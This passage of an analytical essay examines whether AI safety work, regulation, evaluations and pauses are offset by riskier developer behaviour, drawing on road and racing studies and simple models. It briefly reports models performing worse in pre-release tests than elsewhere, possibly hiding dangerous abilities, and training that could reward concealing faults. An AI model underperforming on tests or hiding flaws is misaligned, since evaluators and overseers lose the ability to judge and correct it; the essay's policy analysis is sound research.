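A later study by Andrew Maness covered 662 races between 1994 and 2013. Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), an economics blog, reports his finding that a 10 percent improvement in safety increased recklessness by as much as 3.8 percent. By the same calculation, the offset would be up to 0.34. Maness also estimated that a restraint for the driver's head and neck, energy-absorbing track walls and a redesigned car together led to 3.6 percent more wrecked vehicles. If crashes rise by 3.6 percent, a measure needs to make each crash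 only about 3.5 percent less deadly to avoid a backfire. No driver had died in NASCAR's top three series since 2001 when Building Speed published its article in late 2015. Some of this may have been luck, since deaths were already rare.

In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) studied the effects of NASCAR's rule requiring drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. Econlib quotes their finding that the rule almost completely eliminated serious driver injury while increasing the number of accidents per race. The offset was therefore close to 0 for serious injuries to drivers, but Pope and Tollison also found a greater risk to spectators and pit crews. A full calculation would have to include these people, whom the restraint did not protect.

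The result is very different in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* finds that safety changes made between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties the same on average, which is an offset of 1. The estimated driver response was larger when the analysis considered only changes in the chance that an accident would be fatal.

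It's hard to know how much weight to give this estimate. Formula One has few drivers, so a handful of accidents could change the result. Teams were also trying to build faster cars throughout the period, and would have done so even if safety had not improved. But if the estimate is right, people whose careers depend on speed can sometimes take enough extra risk to cancel out the entire benefit of safety measures.

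### Why offsets are hard to measure

Researchers can't observe how much a measure would have helped if nobody had changed their behaviour, and an engineer's prediction may be wrong. Suppose engineers expect a device to save 20 lives, but it would save only 12 even if people drove as before. If it saves 10, the offset appears to be 0.5 when measured against the prediction. But changed behaviour reduced the number of lives saved only from 12 to 10, so the true offset is about 0.17.

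Other trends can be as large as the effect researchers are looking for. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) reports that the American road death rate fell by an average of 3 percent a year from 1920 to 2010. Six years of that trend reduce the rate by 17 percent, as much as engineers expected from the rules Peltzman studied. Estimates of what the rules achieved can therefore range from nothing to the entire improvement, depending on whether researchers assume the trend would have continued or stopped without them.

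The apparent gain also depends on when it is measured. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, insurance claims fell by 40 percent for six weeks and then returned to normal, according to Building Speed. Deaths were back to their old level within two years. People were presumably more careful while the roads felt unfamiliar. A researcher who studied only the first month would have greatly overestimated the lasting effect.

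Drivers might likewise take years to offset the gain from a safety device. Anderson and colleagues tested for this with seat belts. In one of their main analyses, the stronger laws reduced occupant deaths by about 5 percent in the first year and by nearly 9 percent after four or more years. If drivers had gradually become more careless, the reduction should have shrunk over time.

People may also react more to a change they have just noticed than to a device they use every day. In the Econlib post, Henderson recalls driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour when his young daughter asked to undo her belt to reach a book. He let her, but slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely. He clearly adjusted his driving to the danger, but only briefly, and he was thinking about the belt the whole time, unlike most people who buckle up out of habit.

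Studies that measure deaths per mile, as the two main seat belt studies do, may also miss the extra deaths that occur if people feel safer and make more journeys. A study of AI that recorded only accidents per use would likewise miss any risk added by wider deployment.

Maheshri and Winston criticise most of the data used to study road safety. Police reports describe people who crashed, but not people who avoided a crash through careful driving or better equipment. A common method compares a belted driver with an unbelted passenger in the same car. This shows how well the belt works in a crash, but not whether wearing it made the crash more likely. In a laboratory, people can drive recklessly without getting hurt or paying for repairs. When researchers put cameras in real cars, people may drive differently because they know they are being watched, and the most dangerous drivers are unlikely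 to volunteer.

Maheshri and Winston think that population-wide totals can give credible answers, but only about certain policies and only when a suitable comparison exists. Seat belt laws allow a good comparison because states adopted them at different times. There may be no similar comparison for an AI safety technique that several companies adopt within a few months of each other.

### When people give back more of the gain

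Motor racing should have large offsets, because going slightly faster can win a race. This fits Trammell's explanation that people respond most when danger keeps them far below their ceiling. The Formula One evidence supports it, but the NASCAR figures are no higher than the offset that Cohen and Einav's data would allow for ordinary drivers. The benefit of taking a risk probably explains part of the response, but it doesn't predict its size very well.

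Who gets hurt also matters. In Peltzman's results and in Pope and Tollison's, people inside the cars became safer while people outside them faced more danger. A driver who cares mainly about his own safety has little reason to consider the danger to others, so he could increase total harm while becoming safer himself.

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) found that car insurance led to more road deaths in the United States between 1970 and 1998, apparently because drivers who bore less of the cost of an accident took less care to avoid one. Insurance doesn't make crashes less deadly, so there is no safety gain to measure an offset against. But the study suggests that people can take less care when they are protected from financial loss, as well as when they are protected from injury.

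### A starting estimate

The table gives the offsets that these studies imply. The numbers are rough, and several depend on the assumptions described above.

| Study | Safety measure | Implied offset |
|---|---|---|
| Peltzman | American car-safety rules | About 1, possibly including crowding out |
| Crandall and Graham | American car-safety rules | Well below 1 |
| Cohen and Einav | Seat belts | Not clearly above 0, but possibly as high as 0.7 |
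| Sobel and Nesbit | Safer NASCAR cars | About 0.2 |
| Maness | Safer NASCAR cars | Up to about 0.3 |
| Pope and Tollison | Head and neck restraints in NASCAR | Near 0 for serious driver injuries, unknown for everyone at the track |
| Formula One study | Safety changes from 1963 to 1973 | About 1 |

A reasonable starting estimate is an offset of 0.2 or 0.3, though anything from 0 to 0.7 would be unsurprising. A full offset is possible, but the best-known example of one has not held up well. An offset above 1 would need especially strong evidence. These estimates support both Shah's view that safety measures usually help and a critic's claim that engineers should expect to lose part of the gain.

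The estimate comes entirely from roads and racetracks. People seem to behave the same way elsewhere. For example, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) mention that parents pay less attention to infants in bath seats designed to prevent drowning. But we can't tell from this how many drownings the seats prevent or cause.

The evidence is also about drivers, whereas Collman was worried about AI companies and governments. These may be more like a town that builds a flood levee and then, over several decades, allows houses on land that used to flood, or like a bank that makes riskier loans because its deposits are insured. Companies and governments could offset more or less of the safety gain than drivers do, and we can't tell which from the seat belt data.

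The offset is even harder to measure for one-off catastrophes. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, so researchers can detect a change of a few percent. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent a year. A safety measure would cut it to 0.5 percent if nobody reacted, but companies take more risk and it falls only to 0.75 percent, so half the gain is lost (an offset of 0.5). Over a century, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent without the measure, 53 percent with it, and 39 percent if companies hadn't reacted. These differences are large, but in all three cases a century with a catastrophe and a century without one are both quite likely, so researchers could learn little about the offset from observing a single century.

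## Whether regulation, evaluations and pauses are condemned too

People who doubt technical safety work usually want an alternative. Collman hopes for international controls, Dai wants researchers to expose hidden problems, and Cappelen and colleagues think their argument might support a ban on some AI research. Companies and governments would react to these measures too, so a critic who rejects safety work because of such reactions has to check whether they would also undermine the alternatives.

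Trammell suggests several options for people who worry that developers will offset their safety work. They can choose fields where developers need a long time to respond, since risk is lower in the meantime. If a company was going to release a moderately capable system anyway, they can make it safer without doing the same for a stronger system the company is holding back. They can also prefer work that people underrate, though only up to a point, because a developer can't use a technique it has never heard of. Or they can do something other than safety work, such as pushing for a policy that improves safety and caps capability. He warns that these alternatives might backfire too, for different reasons.

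### Safeguards and caps

If a law requires safeguards but doesn't limit capability, developers can respond by taking more risk, as they can with any other safety measure. The car safety rules Peltzman studied were of this kind, and most later researchers found that riskier driving offset only part of the safety gain. A developer required to install better monitoring might likewise decide that it can now sell a stronger model. The law could also falsely reassure the public if people think a government licence means a chatbot is harmless, when it only means the company met a few specific requirements.

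A tight enough legal cap on capability prevents developers from offsetting safety work by raising capability. In Trammell's example with k = 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 lowered the probability of survival from 0.61 to 0.47. If the law caps capability at its original level of 1, survival rises to 0.78 instead. With a cap of 2, the developer can legally raise capability enough to cancel the whole gain, and survival stays at 0.61.

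A cap by itself may also lead some developers to cut their safety budgets. These developers invest in safety because it allows them to release better products, and they lose that reason if the law forbids those products. A law that also requires safeguards would prevent those cuts, which is a good reason to combine a cap with required safeguards, as Trammell suggests.

The cap also has to limit the right thing. Officials can easily count a company's chips or a model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but the danger depends on what the model can do. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted that companies would get around a limit by building models with fewer parameters and using them more efficiently.

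Officials might also raise the cap whenever AI seems safer, and so compensate on the developers' behalf. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI systems could become. Flexible limits could be better than fixed ones because officials can tighten them as well as loosen them. But they prevent a backfire only if officials are more careful than the developers or know more about the danger.

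A safety standard can make products less safe without anyone becoming more reckless. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. The two companies share the revenue, and customers pay more for a safer product. If the law sets a low standard for the specialist alone, the developer can stop spending on safety and leave the specialist to meet the standard.

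In an example from the simplest version of their model, each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the final product and pays half the square of the number of units it adds. With no law, each company adds 1 unit, so the product has 2 units of safety and each company makes 1.5. If a law requires the specialist's product to have at least 1.8 units, the developer adds nothing and makes 1.8. The specialist adds all 1.8 units and makes only 0.18, which is still better than leaving the market. The law therefore reduces the product's safety from 2 units to 1.8.

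A standard of 2.2 would have made the product safer. The law backfired because it required less than the companies were already providing. Laufer and colleagues also find that suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off. The backfire in their model comes from crowding out, not risk compensation.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a more reassuring result with a different model. In it, a low standard for the specialist companies changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces the developer's investment. However, when regulators make the developer invest more, the specialists invest less. The two models differ on whether a weak standard does harm, but in both, a company invests less in safety when it can rely on another company's safety work.

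### Passing and failing a safety test

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. The test doesn't in itself make the system safer, but a pass lowers perceived risk and a failure raises it. The first step of the critic's argument therefore applies only to tests that systems pass.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 AI systems are dangerous, and a test fails 12 of the dangerous ones and 8 of the safe ones. Of the 80 systems that pass, 8 (10 percent) are dangerous. Of the 20 that fail, 12 (60 percent) are dangerous. If people interpret the results correctly, their estimate of the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent for the systems that pass and rises to 60 percent for those that fail. The average across all 100 systems is still 20 percent, so honest testing, correctly understood, doesn't make people feel safer overall.

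The test can still make companies act more dangerously, depending on what they would have done without it. The table compares four companies, each with a rule about how much risk it will accept.

| The company releases a system if it thinks the chance of danger is | Dangerous systems released without the test | Dangerous systems released with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 20 | 8 |
| Below 15% | 0 | 8 |
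| Below 5%, and it knows how much the test misses | 0 | 0 |
| Below 5%, but it thinks the test catches 19 of the 20 dangerous systems | 0 | 8 |

The test helps with the first company, which would have released everything. It backfires with the second, which understands the test perfectly but would have released nothing without it. The last company is falsely reassured, because it thinks a passing system has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous when the real figure is 10 percent.

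Recent research gives good reason to think that real tests miss a lot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in pre-release tests and how they behave in the real world. It notes that models have sometimes performed worse in tests than elsewhere, which could hide a dangerous ability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended questions. If a company requires 90 percent, the same model might pass with 95 in one format and fail with 80 in the other.

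A better score may also overstate how much safer a model is. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), scores on safety benchmarks often correlate with general capability, so a company can present a more powerful model as a safer one. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns of a false sense of security when training only suppresses a model's dangerous outputs, since further training can easily restore the dangerous abilities.

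These papers show how a test could mislead a company, but not how often a misleading result has led to a release. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) comes closest, warning that benchmark scores can become "de facto deployment justifications" while missing the failures that matter most. This is plausible, but measuring the effect would require knowing what companies would have done without the scores.

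*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) accepts the main criticisms of safety tests but rejects the conclusion that the tests are almost worthless. It recommends working out exactly which claims a test can support. It compares the tests to early drug trials, in which companies took the absence of harm in a small group as evidence that a drug was safe. A side effect that affects one patient in 100 has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a trial of 100 people. Such a trial is useful as long as nobody takes it to rule out rare side effects.

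Researchers can also make the tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes running a new model on a representative sample of real users' conversations, instead of prompts that testers chose for their difficulty. This method generally outperformed traditional evaluations, though the paper still recommends traditional evaluations for rare and extreme risks. But companies will presumably trust a more realistic test more, and false reassurance will shrink only if the test improves faster than their trust in it grows.

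One reader of Trammell's essay thought much technical safety work is valuable for the same reason as evaluations. The reader doubted that danger was holding developers back much yet. If it later did, the greatest threat would be the one developer that underestimated the danger and pressed ahead. Technical research helps developers reach a shared, more accurate view of the risk, so it could be useful even where simply making AI safer would backfire.

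Trammell welcomed this and said that concern about risk compensation could be a reason to keep safety work that way. This is a good defence of research that finds flaws or measures how well safeguards work. It is a weaker defence of research that mainly produces working safeguards, because the better a safeguard works, the more it encourages developers to go further.

### Pauses and stockpiled computing power

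A pause directly limits what developers do, so it doesn't matter whether they feel safe. But Belrose expects them to make up for lost time when the pause ends, and other developers to carry on in the meantime.

She points out that most proposals for a pause left hardware research alone. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after 20 years. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the new hardware immediately, and capability would jump. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. A dollar would buy only about 32 percent more after a one-year pause and 3 percent more after a six-week pause, although companies could also stockpile chips while they waited.

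Belrose thinks that almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, because they leave people little time to notice and correct mistakes. Lifting a pause gradually would make the resulting jump smaller, but she doubts that governments would manage this. She also objects that a pause would hold back alignment research by limiting it to older models. A critic who thinks alignment research does harm can't make this objection, since they would see the delay as an advantage.

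People disagree about whether an overhang would happen. AI Impacts, a research group, concluded that other technologies had not developed one. A reader objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, so little builds up during a pause. AI progress might depend mainly on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models.

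An overhang could even help. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses for 12 months while its stock of computing power grows, and adds up the lab's exposure to danger over time. The pause itself adds only 0.028 to this exposure, because the lab's early AI isn't very dangerous. It then removes 0.201 afterwards, because the extra computing power gets the lab through the dangerous stages faster. So in the paper's model, the catch-up that Belrose fears makes the pause worthwhile, even if nobody learns anything during it.

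The disagreement is about whether speed itself is dangerous. Suppose a lab would normally spend 12 months in a dangerous stage, with a 2 percent risk each month, for a total of about 24 percentage points. If extra hardware gets it through in 6 months at the same monthly risk, the total is 12 points. But if working twice as fast triples the monthly risk, because the staff have no time to investigate warning signs, the total is 36. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that fast catch-up could add risk if danger rises faster than speed does. Belrose gives plausible reasons to expect that, but doesn't measure it.

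Growing computing power also makes a pause harder to enforce. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a trailing developer would at first need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but less than 6 after both had complied with a pause for two years. Inspectors would then have about half as long to notice a secret attempt. If the agreement also limited hardware, this time would shrink more slowly.

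Even a company that pauses voluntarily may offset part of the delay. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company wanted better security and alignment first. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security. But it continued its smaller-scale research, and UA.News reports that Amodei expected this to make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it.

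A pause could also make people more worried about AI. *We're not ready*, a post about pausing and responsible scaling, tentatively supports some kinds of ban even if enforcement is weak at first and hardware keeps improving, because a ban would show other countries that the danger is serious. The post is less positive about a pause that relies on executive orders the next government would probably cancel. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a reader similarly defended a national pause as a stop-gap on the way to international regulation. Belrose replied that calling the pause a stop-gap didn't guarantee that anything stronger would follow, and asked whether a national pause would be worse than none if nothing did.

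Other objections to pauses don't involve offsets. Belrose fears that a world government strong enough to enforce a global pause could become a permanent tyranny. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics worry a slowdown would entrench the largest AI companies just as others are trying to catch up. These could be good reasons to oppose a pause even if it would make an AI accident much less likely.

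### The climber argument applied to a ban

Like the technical safety measures that Cappelen and colleagues distrust, a ban relies on fallible people, including inspectors, customs officers, judges and politicians. A ban with a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year has about a 45 percent chance of collapsing within 30 years. If hardware kept improving at the rate Belrose cites, a dollar would by then buy about 4,000 times as much computing power.

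A LessWrong commenter complained that the philosophers had missed the main safety measure that people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing for, which was to pause or halt AI development. The commenter has a point, because a ban would stop developers from building more powerful AI, whereas the risk compensation argument concerns safety measures that help them build it. But if the ban collapses, developers will resume their work.

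If a ban ends and development resumes gradually from where it left off, the first failure will probably come years later than it would have without the ban, but involve a system about as powerful. The climber argument doesn't count against such a ban, because the failure is no worse. If development instead resumes with a jump, AI might skip the stages at which a smaller failure would have warned people to stop. The ban would then make the first failure worse, and anyone who accepts the climber argument against safety work should accept it against the ban too.

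### Warnings about hidden problems

Dai exempts work that makes hidden problems visible. This work raises perceived risk, so it can't lead to risk compensation in the usual way. But it delays a release only if leaders hold back once they see a problem. A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* doubted that they would, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". An offensive chatbot is a much smaller problem than a possible catastrophe, but this one was very visible and didn't prevent the contract.

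If leaders ignore a warning, the researcher has wasted some effort but hasn't added any danger. The outcome could be worse if leaders respond to the wrong part of the warning. A general who hears that an AI system could shut down a country's power grid may want one. Investors may conclude that a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity must be very profitable.

Leaders might also assume that the problems researchers have shown them are the only ones. Suppose a company knows about three problems and researchers reveal a fourth. The company delays its release until it has solved all four, then feels confident that its system is safe, although two others remain hidden. The warning helped, because the system has one fewer problem, but the company may be more confident than before.

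Dai seems aware of this difficulty. He suggested in the comments that the most important hidden problem may be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't base decisions only on the problems they can see. Nobody can mark that problem as solved and move on, so a warning about it is harder to offset than one about a particular flaw. It's also harder to follow, because a company that takes it seriously still has to decide when to release its system.

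### Cautious companies and cautious countries

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a different reason to prefer policy work. P(doom) is the probability of an AI catastrophe. The essay assumes that new safety standards slow down the labs that adopt them, and that cautious labs adopt more of them than reckless labs do. It also assumes that the most capable labs improve fastest, because they attract more investment and can use their own models for research. If so, safety research could help a reckless lab take the lead and keep it.

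Suppose a cautious lab and a reckless lab are equally likely to build the first extremely powerful system. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the cautious lab wins and 30 percent if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 20 percent. New safety research cuts the cautious lab's risk to 5 percent but also reduces its chance of winning to 30 percent. The overall risk rises to 22.5 percent, although neither lab has become more dangerous. But if the reckless lab adopts enough of the research to lower its risk to 25 percent, the overall risk falls to 19 percent.

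The essay acknowledges that reckless labs might adopt some of the research, but argues that financial pressure makes this less likely. It also discusses several ways caution might benefit a lab. For example, businesses may prefer to buy from safer labs, and a careless lab may lose time when its systems fail. The essay says its weakest assumption may be that caution slows labs down.

This argument starts from almost the opposite claim to risk compensation. Risk compensation predicts that a lab will go faster after adopting a safety technique, while the essay predicts that a cautious lab will go slower. Both could be true of different techniques. An effective safeguard that is easy to adopt might encourage a lab to release a stronger model, while a long series of tests might delay the release. But a critic can't use both arguments against the same technique without explaining how both can be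 true of it.

The essay proposes spending much more on lobbying and policy so that governments can make every lab follow the same standards. A national law would bind both cautious and reckless labs in that country, but cautious countries would presumably pass stricter laws than reckless ones. If we replace the two labs in the example with two countries, and the safety research with a strict law in the cautious country, the risk again rises from 20 to 22.5 percent.

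Belrose's prediction about relocation is a version of this problem. She expects the researchers who care least about safety to join labs in countries without a pause, some of them remotely. She also expects those countries' governments to invest more in AI while they have a chance to get ahead. Less careful people would therefore do the remaining research, even if the pause worked perfectly where it applied.

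ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this effect may be smaller than people think. It estimates that Chinese labs are about 6 to 7 months behind American labs, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the American labs closely. Trailing labs can train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American labs have already tested and learn from leaked ideas. So if American labs held each new model back for six more months, Chinese labs would have to wait longer for models to learn from, and the gap might not change much.

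That example is about delaying releases, which wouldn't slow the development of more powerful models inside American labs. ChinaTalk also considers limits on computing power or on the use of AI to automate AI research. It expects these limits to shrink the United States' lead substantially, but probably not eliminate it. *Agreements Have a Clock* similarly suggests, based on a model, that a leader could pause alone for up to 12 months before a rival that started six months behind overtook it. These are estimates from simplified scenarios, but they imply that the leading country has some room to act alone.

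A single company has less room to pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI and Google both released new models shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. They weren't reacting to the announcement, but their releases show how quickly a company that pauses alone could fall behind.

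There is a good case for preferring national policy to voluntary standards, but uneven adoption is a problem for both. The case is strongest when the cautious country is ahead and the others depend on its progress. If the cautious country is already behind, a strict law will mostly slow its own companies.

| Intervention | How it could be offset | When it escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | Developers release stronger systems or leave safety to other companies | The law also caps capability and sets high enough standards throughout the supply chain |
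| Cap on capability | Developers improve whatever the cap doesn't measure, or officials raise it as AI seems safer | The cap limits what systems can do, and officials judge the danger well |
| Evaluations | Companies release systems they would otherwise have held back | Failed tests stop releases that would otherwise have gone ahead |
| Pause or ban | Developers catch up dangerously fast afterwards, or others carry on | The main developers take part, and limits on hardware or a gradual ending prevent a jump |
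| Warnings | Leaders want the power described, or think they now know every problem | Leaders hold back and allow for problems they can't see |
| Advocacy for national policy | Less careful countries take the lead | Other countries adopt similar rules or depend on the cautious country's progress |

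## Whether the same reasoning is applied to capabilities research

Most people who worry about an AI catastrophe think that capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful or useful, adds to the danger. But if people take more risk when a technology becomes safer, they should take less when it becomes more dangerous. Their caution would then offset some of the harm from capabilities research, just as their extra risk-taking offsets some of the gain from safety work.

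Suppose that AI companies always settle at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, much as Wilde thought drivers settle at a target level of risk. If researchers find a technique that halves the danger, the companies release stronger systems until the risk is back at 10 percent. If other researchers then publish an algorithm that doubles the danger, the companies hold systems back until the risk falls to 10 percent again. Neither discovery changes the risk, so the same reasoning that makes the safety research useless also makes the capabilities research harmless. With an offset above 1 in both directions, meaning that companies more than cancel out each change, making AI more dangerous would even lower the total risk.

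If the offset is only partial, safety work still reduces risk and capabilities research still increases it. With a 30% offset in both directions, a technique that would otherwise remove 10 percentage points of risk removes 7, and an algorithm that would otherwise add 10 points adds 7.

Changes in behavior could also offset safety gains and new dangers to different degrees. For example, a company can release a model in an afternoon, but it can't take back one that people have downloaded. Still, a critic who thinks that boldness cancels safety gains while caution does nothing about new dangers has to explain the difference.

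### Dai's exchange with a suspicious commenter

Dai himself compares the two kinds of research in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, saying that solving visible safety problems brings forward the release of very powerful AI, as capabilities research does. The alignment researcher John Wentworth was apparently one of the first to comment, since a later comment credits "JohnW" with the same view.

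Wentworth mostly agreed with Dai, but for a different reason. He thought that researchers often solve visible problems in ways that make the hidden ones worse, and he wasn't very worried that progress on visible problems would give people unfounded confidence. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the people rating a model's answers rewarded it for concealing a fault, for instance, the training could make hidden problems worse even if no one became bolder.

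Dai asked why Wentworth didn't worry about both. Wentworth replied that the argument about confidence made him suspicious. He said it fits a pattern in which someone makes a straightforward improvement, other people respond by doing something bad, and the conclusion is that nobody should have made the improvement. The standard reply, he said, is that "good things are good". A more sophisticated one is to fix the bad response instead of settling for fewer good things. He didn't necessarily endorse either reply, and he accepted that an argument of this kind could be right.

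Dai thought the case against capabilities research looked very similar, and asked whether Wentworth was suspicious of that too. Wentworth said that case relied less on other people's reactions, because capabilities researchers are directly building something dangerous.

Dai replied that some researchers make theoretical advances that would help others build more capable AI, but don't build any themselves. Even when a researcher does build a more capable system, he said, it causes harm only if other people do something bad, such as releasing it too soon or failing to secure it. He added that capabilities researchers themselves argue that good things are good. They can say that everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and highly capable, so they should work on capabilities and trust others to handle safety.

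Wentworth is right about the most dangerous projects. As another commenter pointed out under the post, a catastrophe could begin while a company is still testing or even training a system. In that case, its developers could cause the catastrophe without anyone else making a bad decision. But Dai is right about research that only helps other people build AI. A paper on a more efficient training method endangers nobody until someone uses the method.

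Still, the training method causes harm if companies just use it as they use other helpful methods, while a safety technique causes harm only if they use it and then add more danger than it removed. So research that adds danger does harm at any offset below 1, while safety work does harm only at an offset above 1. Someone who knew nothing about how companies would react would have a good reason to prefer safety work, even though both kinds of research depend on other people's choices.

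Another commenter argued that Dai's worry proves too much. If researchers make a hidden problem visible, someone may solve it. The commenter said that any progress on alignment also helps capabilities, so by Dai's reasoning all such progress is bad. Dai can reply that some progress helps safety more than capabilities, but he then has to compare the two effects case by case, as anyone defending work on visible problems would.

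Another commenter objected to the slogan that advancing AI capabilities is close to the worst thing a person can do. They thought the slogan frightened alignment researchers away from concrete new ideas, and that capabilities work isn't clearly separate from alignment work. Someone replied that harmful capabilities advances seemed to have been a bigger problem than missed opportunities, but admitted that this would be hard to study without bias.

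### What the release is waiting for

Work on visible safety problems and capabilities research can each bring the release forward, but usually not both at once for the same system. On Dai's assumptions, a company releases a system once it is capable enough to sell and its leaders see no unsolved problems. The release date therefore depends on which of these two conditions is met later.

| | System is capable enough | Visible problems are solved | Release |
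|---|---|---|---|
| Company is waiting for safety | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| Same company, capabilities research two years faster | Year 2 | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| Same company, safety work two years faster | Year 4 | Year 4 | Year 4 |
| Company is waiting for capability | Year 8 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
| Same company, capabilities research two years faster | Year 6 | Year 6 | Year 6 |
| Same company, safety work two years faster | Year 8 | Year 4 | Year 8 |

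If the company is waiting for safety before it releases, faster work on visible problems gives the people studying hidden problems two fewer years, and faster capabilities research doesn't change how long they have. If it is waiting for capability, the reverse is true. A critic who doesn't know which applies can reasonably worry about both. But the more confident they are that safety work is bringing the release forward, the less they can blame capabilities research for doing so. Research that improves both safety and capability, as human feedback training did, can bring the release forward in either case.

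One of the commenters who doubted that companies wait for safety expected competition to make leaders deploy a system even if researchers had clearly shown a 20 percent chance of catastrophic unsolved problems. In reply to a similar objection, Dai said his argument could be restated to cover only the safety problems likely to delay a release. The restated argument is easier to defend but narrower. If few safety problems delay releases, companies are mostly waiting for capabilities to improve, and capabilities research is what brings the danger closer.

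### The reversal in Trammell's model

Trammell's model has a similar division. Much capabilities research raises the developer's capability ceiling, though Trammell doesn't calculate what happens when that ceiling rises. The table applies his formulas to a ceiling that rises from 3 to 6, keeping k at 1 as in the earlier examples.

| Safety work S | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival with a ceiling of 3 | C with a ceiling of 6 | Survival with a ceiling of 6 |
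|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.61 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 6 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.83 | 6 | 0.69 |

When S is 2, the developer chooses a capability of 1, well below either ceiling, so raising the ceiling changes nothing. Doubling safety work backfires, as before. When S is 8, the developer would like a capability of 7 but is held to the ceiling. Raising the ceiling now cuts survival from 0.69 to 0.47. With the ceiling left at 3, doubling safety work increases survival to 0.83.

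In this model, a slightly higher ceiling is harmless whenever a little more safety work backfires, and more safety work helps whenever a higher ceiling does harm. A critic therefore can't use the model to condemn both safety and capabilities research for the same developer at the same time.

A large enough advance can move a developer from one situation to the other. If S is 8 and the ceiling rises from 3 to 20, the developer stops at 7, survival drops to 0.42, and more safety work would lower it further. Capabilities research could therefore create the conditions in which safety work backfires. This is consistent with Trammell's guess that danger might hold developers back more in future, once AI has much more to offer.

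Some capabilities research makes AI more useful without making it more dangerous. In the model, this research can have the same effect as safety work. Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, so making every system twice as useful halves the hazard per unit of benefit, just as doubling S does. A developer that starts at S = 2 responds by building something more dangerous, and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47. A developer already at its ceiling has nothing more dangerous to build, so it gets twice the benefit from the same system and survival doesn't change.

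Research that adds hazard without benefit has the same kind of effect as losing safety work. Suppose someone publishes an attack method that doubles the hazard from every AI system, reducing S from 4 to 2. If the developer carried on as before, survival would fall from 0.47 to 0.22. Instead, the developer cuts capability from 3 to 1, and survival rises to 0.61, higher than before the attack was published. But if S had fallen from 8 to 4 with a capability ceiling of 3, the developer would have stayed at the ceiling, and survival would have dropped from 0.69 to 0.47.

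These results assume a single developer that judges the danger correctly, reacts at once and loses nothing by changing course. Real companies take time to react, so a new danger can do harm before they become more careful. They may also be reluctant to shelve a system that cost billions to build.

A second developer makes a big difference if it is overconfident. Suppose S is 2 but this developer believes it is 8, so it goes to the ceiling. Raising the ceiling from 3 to 6 cuts its survival probability from 0.22 to 0.05 but doesn't affect the well-informed developer. Doubling safety work raises the overconfident developer's survival probability from 0.22 to 0.47 but lowers the well-informed developer's from 0.61 to 0.47.

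If either developer could independently cause a catastrophe and neither reacts to the other, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes starts at about 14 percent. The extra safety work raises it to 22 percent, and the higher ceiling cuts it to 3 percent. In this example, one overconfident developer is enough to make safety work worthwhile and capabilities research very harmful.

### Would the world slow down if safety work stopped?

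Shah tested Collman's argument by reversing it. If lower perceived risk makes people act more dangerously, he said, then higher perceived risk should make them act more safely. But he expected capabilities work to continue at about the same speed even if all work on building safe AI stopped today. He concluded that perceived risk only weakly influences the choices Collman was worried about, such as whether governments demand stronger safety measures.

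In Trammell's terms, Shah's prediction describes developers at their ceiling, who would build the same systems even if there were less safety work. If real companies are in this position, safety work is useful and capabilities research is dangerous.

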